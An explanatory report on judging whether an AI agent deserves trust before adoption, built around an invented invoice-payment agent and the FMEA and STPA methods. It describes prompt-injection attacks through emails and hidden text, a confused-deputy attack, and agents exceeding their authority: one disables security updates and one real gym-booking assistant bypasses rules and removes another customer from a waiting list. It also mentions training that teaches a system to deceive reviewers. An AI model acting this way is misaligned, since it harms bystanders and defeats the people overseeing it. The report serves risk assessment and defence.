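# Assessing what an AI system does and where it fails before an organisation trusts it

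## What an organisation hands over when it trusts an AI system

Companies, hospitals and public bodies now run part of their work on artificial intelligence that someone else built. A supplier trains the AI, other firms write the software around it, and the organisation that uses the product (the adopter) connects it to its own records and lets it shape or carry out decisions. The adopter can rarely inspect how the system works. Even published code leaves most of the system's behaviour unexplained, because that behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers learned in training, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. Before relying on the system, the adopter therefore has to gather evidence from outside about what it does, the specific ways it can fail or cause harm (its failure modes), where its data and components come from, and which of its outputs a person should check.

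Most current AI products are built around a model, a mathematical system that gets its settings from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay a bill on its own. An agent is a larger system in which a model plans steps and takes actions with limited human involvement. It acts through tools, which are programs or services it can call, such as an email account, a database or a payment system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, also lists outside data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an agent.

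Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, separates the work of the model from that of the software around it. The model produces a plan, a ranking or a choice of tool. The surrounding software fetches documents, tracks progress and calls the chosen tool. Most adopters can't change the model but can change much of the surrounding software, so it helps to know which one a given worry concerns.

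Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Provenance is the record of where data, a model or a component came from and what anyone has done to it since. A bank statement that a clerk downloads from the bank has a different provenance from one that a stranger forwards, though the two may look identical on screen.

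### Trusted and trustworthy

In security engineering, a trusted system is one whose failure can break the adopter's security, whether or not it deserves anyone's reliance. A payroll program that can send money is trusted from the day someone connects it to the bank, even if the finance department has no confidence in it. A trustworthy system is one for which there is enough evidence to justify relying on it for a stated task. Alglave takes a very similar definition, based on "sufficient evidence", from an engineering publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An adopter can make a system trusted in an afternoon, but finding out whether it is trustworthy takes longer and often happens afterwards.

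*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews how philosophers and psychologists use the words "trust" and "trustworthiness". Their usage differs a little, but they agree that trust is an attitude someone holds towards another party, that trustworthiness is a property of that party, and that both vary with the task and the situation. When trust doesn't match trustworthiness, people may misuse a system they trust too much or fail to use a good one they trust too little.

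The same review reports a finer distinction between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches what the system can really do. A buyer who reads a convincing but forged performance report has justified trust in a bad product, while one who simply guesses right has well-grounded trust without justification. An adopter has only evidence to go on, so it can aim for justified trust and can only hope that this trust is also well grounded. It can protect itself against forged or flattering reports by gathering several kinds of evidence from people with different interests.

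Even reading a system's source code can settle little about what the system does, as Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how he altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into the form a machine runs. Whenever his compiler compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a secret password. Whenever it compiled a new compiler, it inserted the code that added the password and the code that copied both changes into later compilers. Thompson could then delete every trace of the changes from the source. Someone could read all the source code of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, and still run a system with a back door in it. According to a second-hand account in the online notes *Trusting Trust*, a colleague eventually caught the altered compiler by observing what it did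 rather than by reading its source, because a bug made the file grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### The inventory, and an invoice agent

Before looking for evidence, an organisation needs to know what it stands to lose. It can list five things: the data the system can read, the actions it can take, the judgements people will rely on, the people and other systems that accept its output, and the supplier's power to change the system.

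In this invented example, a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a week, worth £1,500 each on average and £1.5 million in total. An AI agent opens each invoice as it arrives by email, reads the supplier, amount and order number, looks for the matching order in the purchasing database, and prepares a payment. A member of the finance staff approves the week's payments in one batch, and the payment system sends the money.

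| What the company hands over | Entry for the invoice agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Data it can read | The invoice mailbox, with attachments from any sender; the purchasing database; supplier records, including bank details; two years of past payments |
| Actions it can take | Create draft payments; mark invoices as matched; email queries to suppliers; edit supplier records. It cannot release a payment |
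| Judgements people rely on | That the invoice is genuine, that the company ordered and received the goods, that the amount is right, that nobody has paid it already |
| Who and what accepts its output | The member of staff who approves the batch; the payment system; the ledger; the monthly budget report; the auditors |
| Supplier's power to change it | The supplier hosts the model and can replace it, or alter its standing instructions, without asking. The contract requires notice of planned outages only |

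Giving an agent access to data creates two risks. The first is that the agent can leak anything it can read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that such systems gather user requests, internal documents and the keys to other services in one place, which makes them attractive to thieves. The second is that anything the agent reads can also carry a stranger's words to the model. The company's purchasing database is fairly safe from this, but anyone who knows the mailbox's address can write to it.

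Under actions, the company should list the permissions the agent actually holds, not those its job description implies. The two seldom agree. In the example, nobody decided that the agent should edit suppliers' bank details; that permission came with access to the supplier records. The joint guidance describes a similar hypothetical scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a legitimate agent carried out every step. The organisation's decisions in this scenario are ordinary administrative ones. A company that lists its agent's permissions can easily interrupt such an attack,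 in the example by removing the right to edit supplier records.

When an organisation lists what it hands over to an AI system, judgements are the easiest item to leave out, because no list of permissions contains them. Once the screen shows "matched", the person approving the batch has probably stopped looking at the order. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, describe this as people using a system's claims in their own reasoning. They consider this dangerous because failures are uneven and hard to see. In their account, a system can do well on one task and fail on a similar one, with answers that look equally complete. They also observe that someone may accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence, or merely because the display encourages it. A count of correct decisions would not distinguish these cases, though only the person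 who looked at the evidence is likely to catch the next mistake.

The invoice company has an approval step, but nothing in its inventory so far amounts to verification. Approval means a person permits a proposed action before the system carries it out. Verification means checking an output against a source other than the system, such as the original order or a phone call to the supplier. Lumbroso (2026) notes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone who understands nothing about the output can satisfy a rule that requires only a decision to approve or reject.

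People who never chose to rely on an AI system come to rely on it when they use work built on its output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends Thompson's concern from compilers to chains of agents that write software. One agent designs, another writes code to the design, and a third tests it. A developer who approved the design once and never reread it still relies on it in everything built on top. Likewise, a manager who reads the budget report in November has no reason to know that they are relying on how a model read a smudged PDF invoice in September.

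Because the supplier can change the system, all the other evidence about it can go out of date. If the company tests the agent in January and the supplier replaces the model in March, the January results describe a system the company no longer uses. The system can also change without the supplier intending it, since the six agencies warn of tools and agents that load new software packages while running. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that nobody will fully understand these systems and asks what would make a partial understanding good enough for accountability. One of his six conditions is that someone keeps that understanding up to date as the system changes. To meet this condition, the company first needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of a new model and, preferably, to let the company stay on the old one while it repeats its tests.

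### For which task, under which conditions, with what loss

Once the inventory is filled in, "do we trust it?" becomes several questions with different answers. V and colleagues illustrate this with a software patch. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the most important thing is that it is correct and fits the surrounding code, and the developer will probably notice if it does not. If an agent commits the same patch without review, the severity of a failure matters most, because nobody will notice a subtle fault until the software breaks. The evidence people should demand therefore depends on how they rely on the patch. The argument is conceptual and the paper offers no measurements, but the reasoning seems sound.

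The adopter should ask which task it would trust the system with, under which conditions, and what it would lose if the system failed. For example, the invoice agent copies amounts from invoices, and it updates a supplier's bank details when someone emails to say that they have changed.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the agent misreads the amount on 1% of invoices, or ten a week, and that the average mistake is £40. The mistakes add up to £400 a week, or about £20,800 a year, but the company will recover much of this because suppliers complain about underpayments and a reconciliation can find overpayments. Now suppose that once in the year a fraudulent email gets the agent to change a large supplier's bank details, and the next payment of £60,000 goes to a thief. That one failure costs nearly three times as much as the year's 520 misread invoices, and the money is probably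 gone. The AI vendor could truthfully claim 99% accuracy in copying amounts, but that figure wouldn't measure how often the agent wrongly changes bank details.

Conditions also matter. Good results on typed invoices from established suppliers are weak evidence about handwritten ones, credit notes, foreign currencies or a supplier's first invoice. A useful answer for the company might be that the agent may copy amounts up to £5,000 from typed invoices from suppliers already on file, where a mistake costs little and comes to light within a month. That claim is specific enough to test, unlike "the agent is trustworthy".

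The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than many buyers will like. Copying invoices into a form for a clerk to check is such a task, but preparing £1.5 million of payments a week hardly fits that description. A company that uses an agent for those payments anyway should at least know that it is going against the advice.

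### Is this just supplier risk management?

A finance director might reasonably say that none of this is new, because the company already depends on a bank, a payroll bureau and an accounting package. It cannot inspect how any of them works internally, so it manages the risk with contracts, access controls, audits and insurance.

Much of this is right, and the security agencies agree. They tell organisations to manage AI within their existing cyber security frameworks because AI systems are IT systems and face most of the same threats. The familiar principles still apply: giving each system the least access it needs, placing several independent controls in the way of a serious loss, monitoring, and rehearsing the response to an incident. So does the accounting rule that the person who adds a supplier should not also be the one who pays it. Dykstra adds that buyers have never fully understood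 complex products. Formal schemes for evaluating security products exist because no buyer could inspect them alone. An organisation that treats AI as wholly new will probably neglect controls that would have worked.

Three things do differ, though, and each weakens a method on which supplier management leans.

An accounting package that handles an invoice correctly will nearly always do so again, but an agent may take different actions on identical requests. As the six agencies note, this happens because the model's output involves chance and because the surrounding context changes from one run to the next. The supplier's demonstration, in which the agent matches an awkward invoice correctly, shows the result of only one run. To learn how often the agent gets that invoice right, the company has to run the agent on it many times.

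In a language model, instructions also mix with data. When an invoice contains the sentence "our bank details have changed, please update your records", an accounting package stores it as text. A language model receives it in the same stream as the company's own instructions, and Alglave observes that the distinction between content and instructions does not seem apparent in current systems. Human clerks fall for fake invoices too, but an agent that extracts all the text from a page may also follow instructions a clerk would not see, such as white text on a white background.

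The last difference is that nobody can write a complete specification. The company told the agent to match invoices to orders and prepare payments. It did not say what to do with an invoice 3% above the order, a delivery split across two months or a freight charge that nobody had agreed to. It bought an agent partly to avoid writing all those rules. But this leaves a tester without a complete list of correct behaviour to check the agent against, and an agent can meet its stated goal in a way its user would never have accepted. The agencies describe an agent told to keep a server running that switches off security updates because they require a restart.

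Something like this has already happened outside the laboratory. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case that ABC News had reported the day before. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The assistant would have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place. The notice relies on one press report and does not indicate how common such cases are, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

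A stronger version of the finance director's objection is that the company also relies on its staff, and nobody has a complete specification of an accounts clerk or can see what goes on in the clerk's head. Dykstra takes this seriously, but replies that institutions have developed around human delegates which software agents lack. A clerk who signs something off can be questioned about it and sanctioned. Clerks work slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up. An outsider who wants to manipulate a clerk has to deceive a person, which organisations train staff to resist, while anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to steer it. Clerks also say when they are unsure, whereas current models write in much the same confident tone whether or not they have grounds for confidence.

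The point about responsibility seems the strongest of these. Many clerks bluff too, and speed is a problem only if the company lets the agent run faster than anyone can check. But if the agent pays a thief, the company cannot discipline it. Unless someone has decided beforehand who answers for the agent's mistakes, the person who clicked "approve" on a batch of 1,000 is likely to get the blame. Dykstra claims only that delegating to software differs from delegating to people, not that people are safe.

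The finance director can therefore keep the contracts and access controls, but also needs evidence that a supplier questionnaire will not produce. Six kinds are available. The first is analysis on paper, done before anyone switches the system on, which starts from the inventory and identifies how the system could fail. The joint guidance groups these possible failures into risks of privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Provenance records trace where the data, model and components came from, and help show whether someone could have tampered with them, for instance by poisoning the training data. Reliability tests measure how often the system does its task properly in ordinary conditions, and adversarial tests examine what a hostile outsider can make it do. Reports and logs from real use reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, usually after they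 have affected someone. Experiments on human reviewers measure how many of a system's mistakes people catch, and the value of the invoice company's weekly approval depends entirely on this.

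## Finding failure modes by analysis before deployment

An organisation can learn a good deal about how an AI system might fail before deploying it. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical devices analyse failures in advance because waiting to learn from the first accident is too dangerous, and two of their methods also apply to AI agents. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part of a process could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), it starts with the losses the organisation could not accept and works backwards to the decisions that might lead to them. An adopter can use both methods without looking inside the model, given a few people who know the work and an accurate list of what the system can read and change.

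### Taking the process apart

A 2019 handbook from US and German car-industry associations divides FMEA into seven steps, which Quality Digest (2020) explains. The team first sets the scope, breaks the process into operations and states the function of each. It then negates each function to get a failure mode, so "copy the amount from the invoice" becomes "copies the wrong amount". For each failure mode, the team asks what it would lead to (the effect) and why it would happen (the cause), and notes any existing controls that would prevent the failure or detect it afterwards. The team scores each failure mode, changes whatever the scores show to be inadequate, scores again and records the result.

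Each failure is scored from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how much harm the failure would do, occurrence is how often it would happen, and detection is how likely it is to go unnoticed. A 10 is the worst score on all three scales, so a high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, from 1 to 1,000, which teams have traditionally used to decide what to fix first.

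For the invented invoice agent, three rows of the analysis might look like this. The scores and controls are illustrative.

| Function and failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update supplier records: accepts a false change of bank account | The next payment goes to a thief | An email that poses as the supplier | The person approving the batch, who sees only names and totals | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |
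| Email queries to suppliers: quotes another supplier's prices | A supplier learns a competitor's terms | The agent has both suppliers' records in front of it when it writes | None; nobody reads the queries | 6 × 2 × 9 = 108 |
| Copy amounts: misreads an amount | The company pays too much or too little | A smudged scan | Accounting software compares payments with suppliers' statements every month | 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 |

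Misread amounts are the failure that the finance staff would complain about, because they would see ten a week. This row still comes last because the monthly comparison catches most of them while the company can recover the money. The email row was included only because someone went through the agent's functions one at a time. That review was needed because few people in a finance department would have thought of a polite query about a missing order number as a risk.

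The detection score deserves the most suspicion. According to Quality Digest, the 2019 handbook gives a control that depends on a person inspecting the work a 6 for detection at best, however careful that person is. If a clerk did the monthly comparison by reading down two columns of figures, the misread amount would score at least 5 × 6 × 6 = 180, twice the figure in the table. A team that gives its weekly approval a 2 because the approver is conscientious is assuming that the approver will catch errors, which is what it most needs to find out.

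### What multiplication hides

The scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but the gaps between them have no fixed size. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which applies the three scales to quality checks in radiotherapy, states that its scores are ordinal judgements by experts, not direct measurements of risk.

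Multiplying the scores treats them as measurements anyway. A failure that could ruin the company but is rare and easy to notice scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A middling failure scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so it takes priority. This ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the team wrote 20 instead of 10 for the worst grade of severity, the grades would stay in the same order, but the first failure would score 80 and overtake the second.

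Two very different failures can also get the same score. In Quality Digest's example, one scores 10 × 8 × 3 and the other 3 × 8 × 10, both 240. The first rarely gets past inspection, but can kill a customer when it does. The second gets past inspection nearly every time, but at worst it annoys someone.

The people who maintain the method have long known about this. The Automotive Industry Action Group's manual (AIAG, 2008) suggested that teams should not use the product as their main measure of risk, and teams already had to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. The 2019 handbook replaced the product with a table, where a team looks up its three scores to find a high, medium or low "action priority". The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, added action priority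 to its own FMEA standard. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that a team must act or improve the controls when the priority is high, and should do so when it is medium.

Even a failure that could kill someone and that nobody could detect gets a low priority if its occurrence score is 1, which the handbook reserves for failures that cannot physically happen. The company could write in the agent's standing instructions that it must never change bank details. But the handbook gives any control that relies on compliance an occurrence score of at least 2, and an instruction to a language model seems at best to be a control of that kind. If the company instead removes the agent's permission to edit supplier records, the agent cannot change bank details through those records, and the failure can fairly get a 1.

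Action priority is a better way to rank the rows. It does nothing for a failure that has no row.

### When every part works

An FMEA team examines a system one component at a time, so it finds components that fail. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects accidents in which no component failed. In one, ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because people could not drive their rental cars off the boats. A local rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries and the devices worked as intended, but the ferries moved the parked cars while their engines were off, which triggered the devices.

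A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, makes the same point by separating reliability from safety. FMEA is good at finding where a system is unreliable, even when the failure isn't unsafe, as with an invoice agent that crashes every morning. STPA helps find unsafe behaviour in a system that works reliably, such as an agent that pays a thief promptly and accurately and logs the payment correctly.

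STPA has four steps, and a single action in the invoice example, the approver's release of a payment, is enough to show them.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they value and are not prepared to give up. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the invoice company, one loss is money paid to someone it does not owe, and the hazard is "a payment leaves for an account that the supplier does not control". Another loss is a supplier that stops delivering, and the hazard is "a valid invoice stays unpaid after its due date". Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and not naming components in them. A hazard such as "the model misreads the account number" assumes a cause before the team has looked for one.

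In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The approver can release or hold a payment. The agent can write draft payments and edit supplier records. The diagram also shows that most of what the approver knows about a payment comes from a screen the agent fills in, which is easy to overlook without drawing it.

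The third step is to go through each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | "Release payment" in the invoice example (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The approver does not release a valid payment by its due date |
| Someone gives it | The approver releases a payment when the account on file belongs to a thief |
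| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The approver releases a payment before anyone has confirmed a change of account with the supplier |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A standing approval for a supplier stays in force after the supplier's account changes |

The last kind applies only to commands that stay in force for a while, such as the standing approvals many companies have, and not to a single release.

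The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The explanation depends largely on what the person in control believes, or the program in control has recorded, about the state of the system. Thomas (2024) uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost after its legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent. The sensors registered a touchdown, so the software recorded that the craft was on the ground and shut off the engines 40 metres up, which would have been the correct action if the craft had landed.

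### A safeguard that checks nothing

Suppose the invoice company wants to lower the 216 in its FMEA. It installs software that compares the bank account on every draft payment with the account in the supplier's record and blocks the payment if they differ. The approver sees a green tick beside each payment that passes. Because the check is automatic, the team changes the detection score from 8 to 2. The row now comes to 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 and drops to the bottom of the list.

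In the second line of the table above, the approver releases a payment although the account on file belongs to a thief. Even a careful approver could do this. On Monday, someone posing as a supplier emails a new account number. The agent's job includes keeping supplier records up to date, so it edits the record. On Thursday, a genuine invoice arrives from the same supplier, and the agent drafts a payment to the account in the record. The software shows a tick because the account number on the payment matches the one in the record. The approver takes the tick to mean that the account is the supplier's and releases the money.

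Each part did what the company asked. The agent kept the record current, the software compared two numbers correctly, and the approver followed the procedure. But the tick showed only that the agent's draft matched the agent's own edit. The company could compare drafts with a copy of the records that the agent can't edit, or hold the first payment after any change until someone has phoned the supplier on a number on file before the change.

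The drawing shows that both numbers come from the same place. A sharp FMEA team might have noticed this too, since the method doesn't forbid it. But the FMEA row has one box for existing controls and one for a detection score, and a team filling them in will tend to ask how well the software compares the numbers rather than where they come from.

STPA also covers correct commands that have no effect. Suppose the approver puts an invoice on hold because the company disputes the delivery. The next week, the agent finds that the invoice is unpaid and matches an order, so it drafts the payment again. A colleague who is approving payments that week and hasn't heard of the dispute releases it, so the hold fails without any attack or misread figure.

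### The case for STPA, and its cost

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA in their joint guidance for much the same reason. They describe an agent as a mixture of models, people, safeguards, data, tools and hardware, and say that security problems often come from how these parts interact, so analysing each part separately is not enough. They think monitoring cannot easily catch what such an analysis misses, because agents produce long chains of reasoning and enormous, repetitive logs, and logs kept in one place seldom cover the whole system. They also recommend a version of STPA for security and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents.

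All this appears in the part of the guidance on future risks, which the agencies address to security practitioners and researchers helping to develop standards. The agencies make a general argument and do not report a case in which STPA found a fault in an agent that another method had missed. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. However, they are describing their own method, and the comparisons concern other engineered systems, not language models.

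The claim about cost is also hard to reconcile with other findings. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. The invoice example has six commands, counting four for the agent and two for the approver. At the same rate, these would give 24 unsafe commands and 96 scenarios. A finance team will not write that many, but it could sensibly start with the two commands that can send money to the wrong place, releasing a payment and editing a supplier record, and leave the rest for later. Newcomers may also get stuck when writing scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure, partly to help them and partly so that a reviewer can see which scenarios are missing.

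### What people have found by using these methods on language models

Engineers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). The example closest to an office agent is in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a hypothetical agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, each harmless on its own, for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Although nobody has attacked it, the agent moves the meeting and sends colleagues an email that names the appointment as the reason.

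Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems in advance. They list the people the agent affects, including the user's colleagues who never chose to use it, and ask what each of them values. They then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. These colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notice. The researchers derive two requirements from these losses. The agent must leave private details out of emails unless the user allows them, and it must send a notice promptly after every change. Each requirement limits the other, since an agent could prevent leaks by sending no emails or keep everyone informed by explaining everything.

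They then turn the requirements into rules that separate software could enforce before each tool call. The software would always block some sequences of actions, require others, allow some without asking, and ask the user about the rest. In a formal model of the agent without any rules, a checking program quickly found a way for private data to reach an outside email. With the rules in place, it found none, and harmless tasks still went through.

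These results are preliminary, because the researchers checked a mathematical model over sequences of limited length and had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on someone or something labelling the appointment as private. Without that label, the rule won't block anything. Still, the invoice company could use the idea for the row in its FMEA that has no control. If each supplier's prices were labelled, software could stop an email that would send them to a competitor.

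*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that helps engineers with hazard analysis. The hazards include a call to the model that is not logged, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and two documents produced by different versions of the model without anyone noticing. A buyer of ordinary office AI could add these hazards to its own list. They concern the software around the model, which an adopter can often change.

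*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adapts the checklist of unsafe commands to a system in which language models call other programs. Its six entries cover commands that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. The researchers found language models useful for working through such a list systematically. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had physicists, engineers and programmers use four language models to propose failure modes for a radiotherapy planning program, to see whether the models could add to what experts list. Such help is easy to get and a tired team may welcome it, but a language model used to predict how another might fail will probably share some of its blind spots.

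### Five kinds of risk, and some longer lists

A team that starts from scratch tends to list the failures it has already seen. Published catalogues help it consider others. The joint guidance, for example, sorts the risks of agents into five categories and gives a hypothetical scenario for each.

| Category | Scenario in the guidance | Where the invoice company might look (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
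| Privilege: the agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool of a procurement agent and gains all the agent's powers | The right to edit bank details, which nobody chose to grant |
| Design and configuration: insecure choices in setting the system up | A support agent goes on using permissions that it received at start-up after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component | A payment approval that stays valid after the draft changes |
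| Behaviour: the agent acts in unexpected or exploitable ways | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both | An invoice with a request in its small print |
| Structure: the connections between agents, tools and data spread a fault | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system overloads, then accept one another's invented results | A budget report that repeats a misread amount |
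| Accountability: nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents share the work of approving payments, and no one can find out which of them made the error | A log that shows who clicked "approve" but not what the agent had read |

The procurement scenario is the closest to the invoice agent, and the guidance calls its pattern the "confused deputy". The attacker has few rights and could not approve a payment directly, so they send requests to an agent that can. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept what it does without checking.

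The agencies file this scenario under privilege, but it also involves most of the other categories. The organisation reviewed the permissions only once, which is a configuration problem. The other agents routinely accept the agent's output, which is a structural problem. The logs record a legitimate agent doing legitimate things, which is an accountability problem. Arguing over which heading a failure belongs under wastes a company's time. The five headings are more useful as prompts for examining the same step in the process.

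*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a longer list of 12 failure modes for use in an FMEA, each with typical causes, signs for detecting it, and controls. The list is sorted into four levels, which are the technical component, the loop in which the agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and the people who govern it. The signs are the main addition to the joint guidance. For unsafe actions, for example, an adopter might watch for attempts to reach passwords or run destructive commands. The list also includes less obvious failures that a security agency might overlook, such as an agent that keeps using an out-of-date entry in its memory. It has no scores, and could hardly have them, because severity depends on what the agent is used for. An out-of-date memory entry is more serious in an agent that schedules payments than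 in one that schedules lunches.

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) arranges failures in 11 layers and links them to about 47 kinds of reliability study. This is useful for a team that knows which failures it is worried about but not how to test for them.

In security, the best-known lists come from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, and from MITRE, whose ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI. The agencies recommend both as starting points but warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and ATLAS focus on weaknesses in the models, and so may miss attacks that only work on agents. They also point readers to a newer OWASP list for agentic applications. Whichever list a company uses, it will need to rewrite the entries for its own system. For example, "excess permissions" might become "the invoice agent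 can edit bank details".

### Guessed frequencies and missing rows

The occurrence score looks like a frequency, and in older versions of FMEA it was close to one. A 10 meant that the failure happened at least half the time, and a 1 meant at most once in 1.5 million opportunities. A factory that makes the same part repeatedly can base the score on a count of its failures, but a company that has not yet deployed its agent has no failures to count, so its score of 3 for a false bank account is someone's opinion.

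Even specialists' opinions differ a lot. In *A Clinical Risk Assessment of a 3D-Printed Patient-Specific Scaffold*, clinicians scored 13 ways in which a printed implant could fail. The highest average product was 45.7, with a standard deviation of 27.7, and the next highest was 37.8. With such a spread, the order of the two means little. For AI, the guesses can be vaguer still. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training teaches a system to deceive its reviewers, and rates the occurrence as "Low but non-zero", which would be hard to disprove by observation.

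It is also hard to calculate an overall risk from such scores. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a model for the risk that remains once an agent's controls are in place. Among the open problems it lists are that the model relies on experts to supply the values and treats several of its factors as independent. Assuming independence can understate the risk. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the invoice agent misreads 1% of the 1,000 invoices it handles each week, and that the company adds a second agent to check its work. If the checker misses one mistake in ten, multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught mistake a week. But if both agents run on the same model, a smudge that misleads the first will often mislead the second. If the checker therefore misses half of the first agent's mistakes, five a week get through. Pan and colleagues cite experiments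 in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and for this reason warn against multiplying their reliabilities.

FMEA can work better once there are observed failures to count. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses it to sort failures by severity, probability and exposure after monitoring software has flagged them, and sends the most severe to a person. Before deployment, an occurrence score is better read as a prediction that a test could confirm or refute.

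Failures that nobody thought of are harder to deal with, because they have no score to correct. Nair and colleagues observe that FMEA depends heavily on the experience of the experts who carry it out. STPA gives experts more thorough questions, but it too covers only the commands that someone has drawn in the diagram. The assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list is an example. An analyst listing its functions would have written "book a class" and thought of wrong dates and double bookings. To find the actual failure, the analyst would have had to ask what else the booking system allowed the assistant to do.

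Listing permissions as well as functions narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The agencies warn that agents may combine tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. The invoice agent has four kinds of action, which makes 64 possible sequences of three. An agent with 20 tools has 8,000 such sequences, even without counting differences in what it writes in each message. No team will check all of these by hand, so some failures will first appear in testing or in use. When one does, Quality Digest advises adding it to the analysis and asking why the planning missed it. In the gym's case, it might be because nobody had looked at what the booking system let a customer's software change.

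## What provenance records show about data, models and components

Provenance records can show where an AI system's model and data came from. For example, they could show that the account number beside the green tick on the invoice company's payment screen came from a stranger's email. Someone could keep these records for at least six layers of an AI system. Many adopters buy a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) private. These adopters can get good records for some layers and almost none for others.

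| Layer | Record that can exist | Who can produce it | What the adopter of a closed model can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A list of sources, with dates, licences and filtering | The developer | A published summary, often a vague one |
| Model weights | A hash and a signature for each file | The developer, or a host that holds the files | Nothing it can check, because it never holds the files |
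| Fine-tuning data, which adapts a trained model to a task | The examples and where each came from | Whoever does the fine-tuning | Full records of its own examples, but rarely of the supplier's |
| Documents the system reads while it works | The source, time and version of each document | The adopter | Everything, if it keeps logs |
| Tools and software packages | A list of components and versions, with hashes and signatures | Their makers and the adopter | A full list of what it installs itself; the supplier's list if the contract requires one |
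| The model version the supplier serves today | A fixed version name, tied to published test results | The supplier | A name that it cannot check |

### How a hash and a signature work

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into one of 2^256 possible numbers, usually shown as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

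Suppose the finance manager approves the company's supplier list on Friday and stores its hash. On Monday, a program calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the list is the one the manager approved. If someone changed even one account number over the weekend, the hashes will differ, but they won't show which number changed. The company must store Friday's hash separately from the list, because an intruder who can replace both can make them match.

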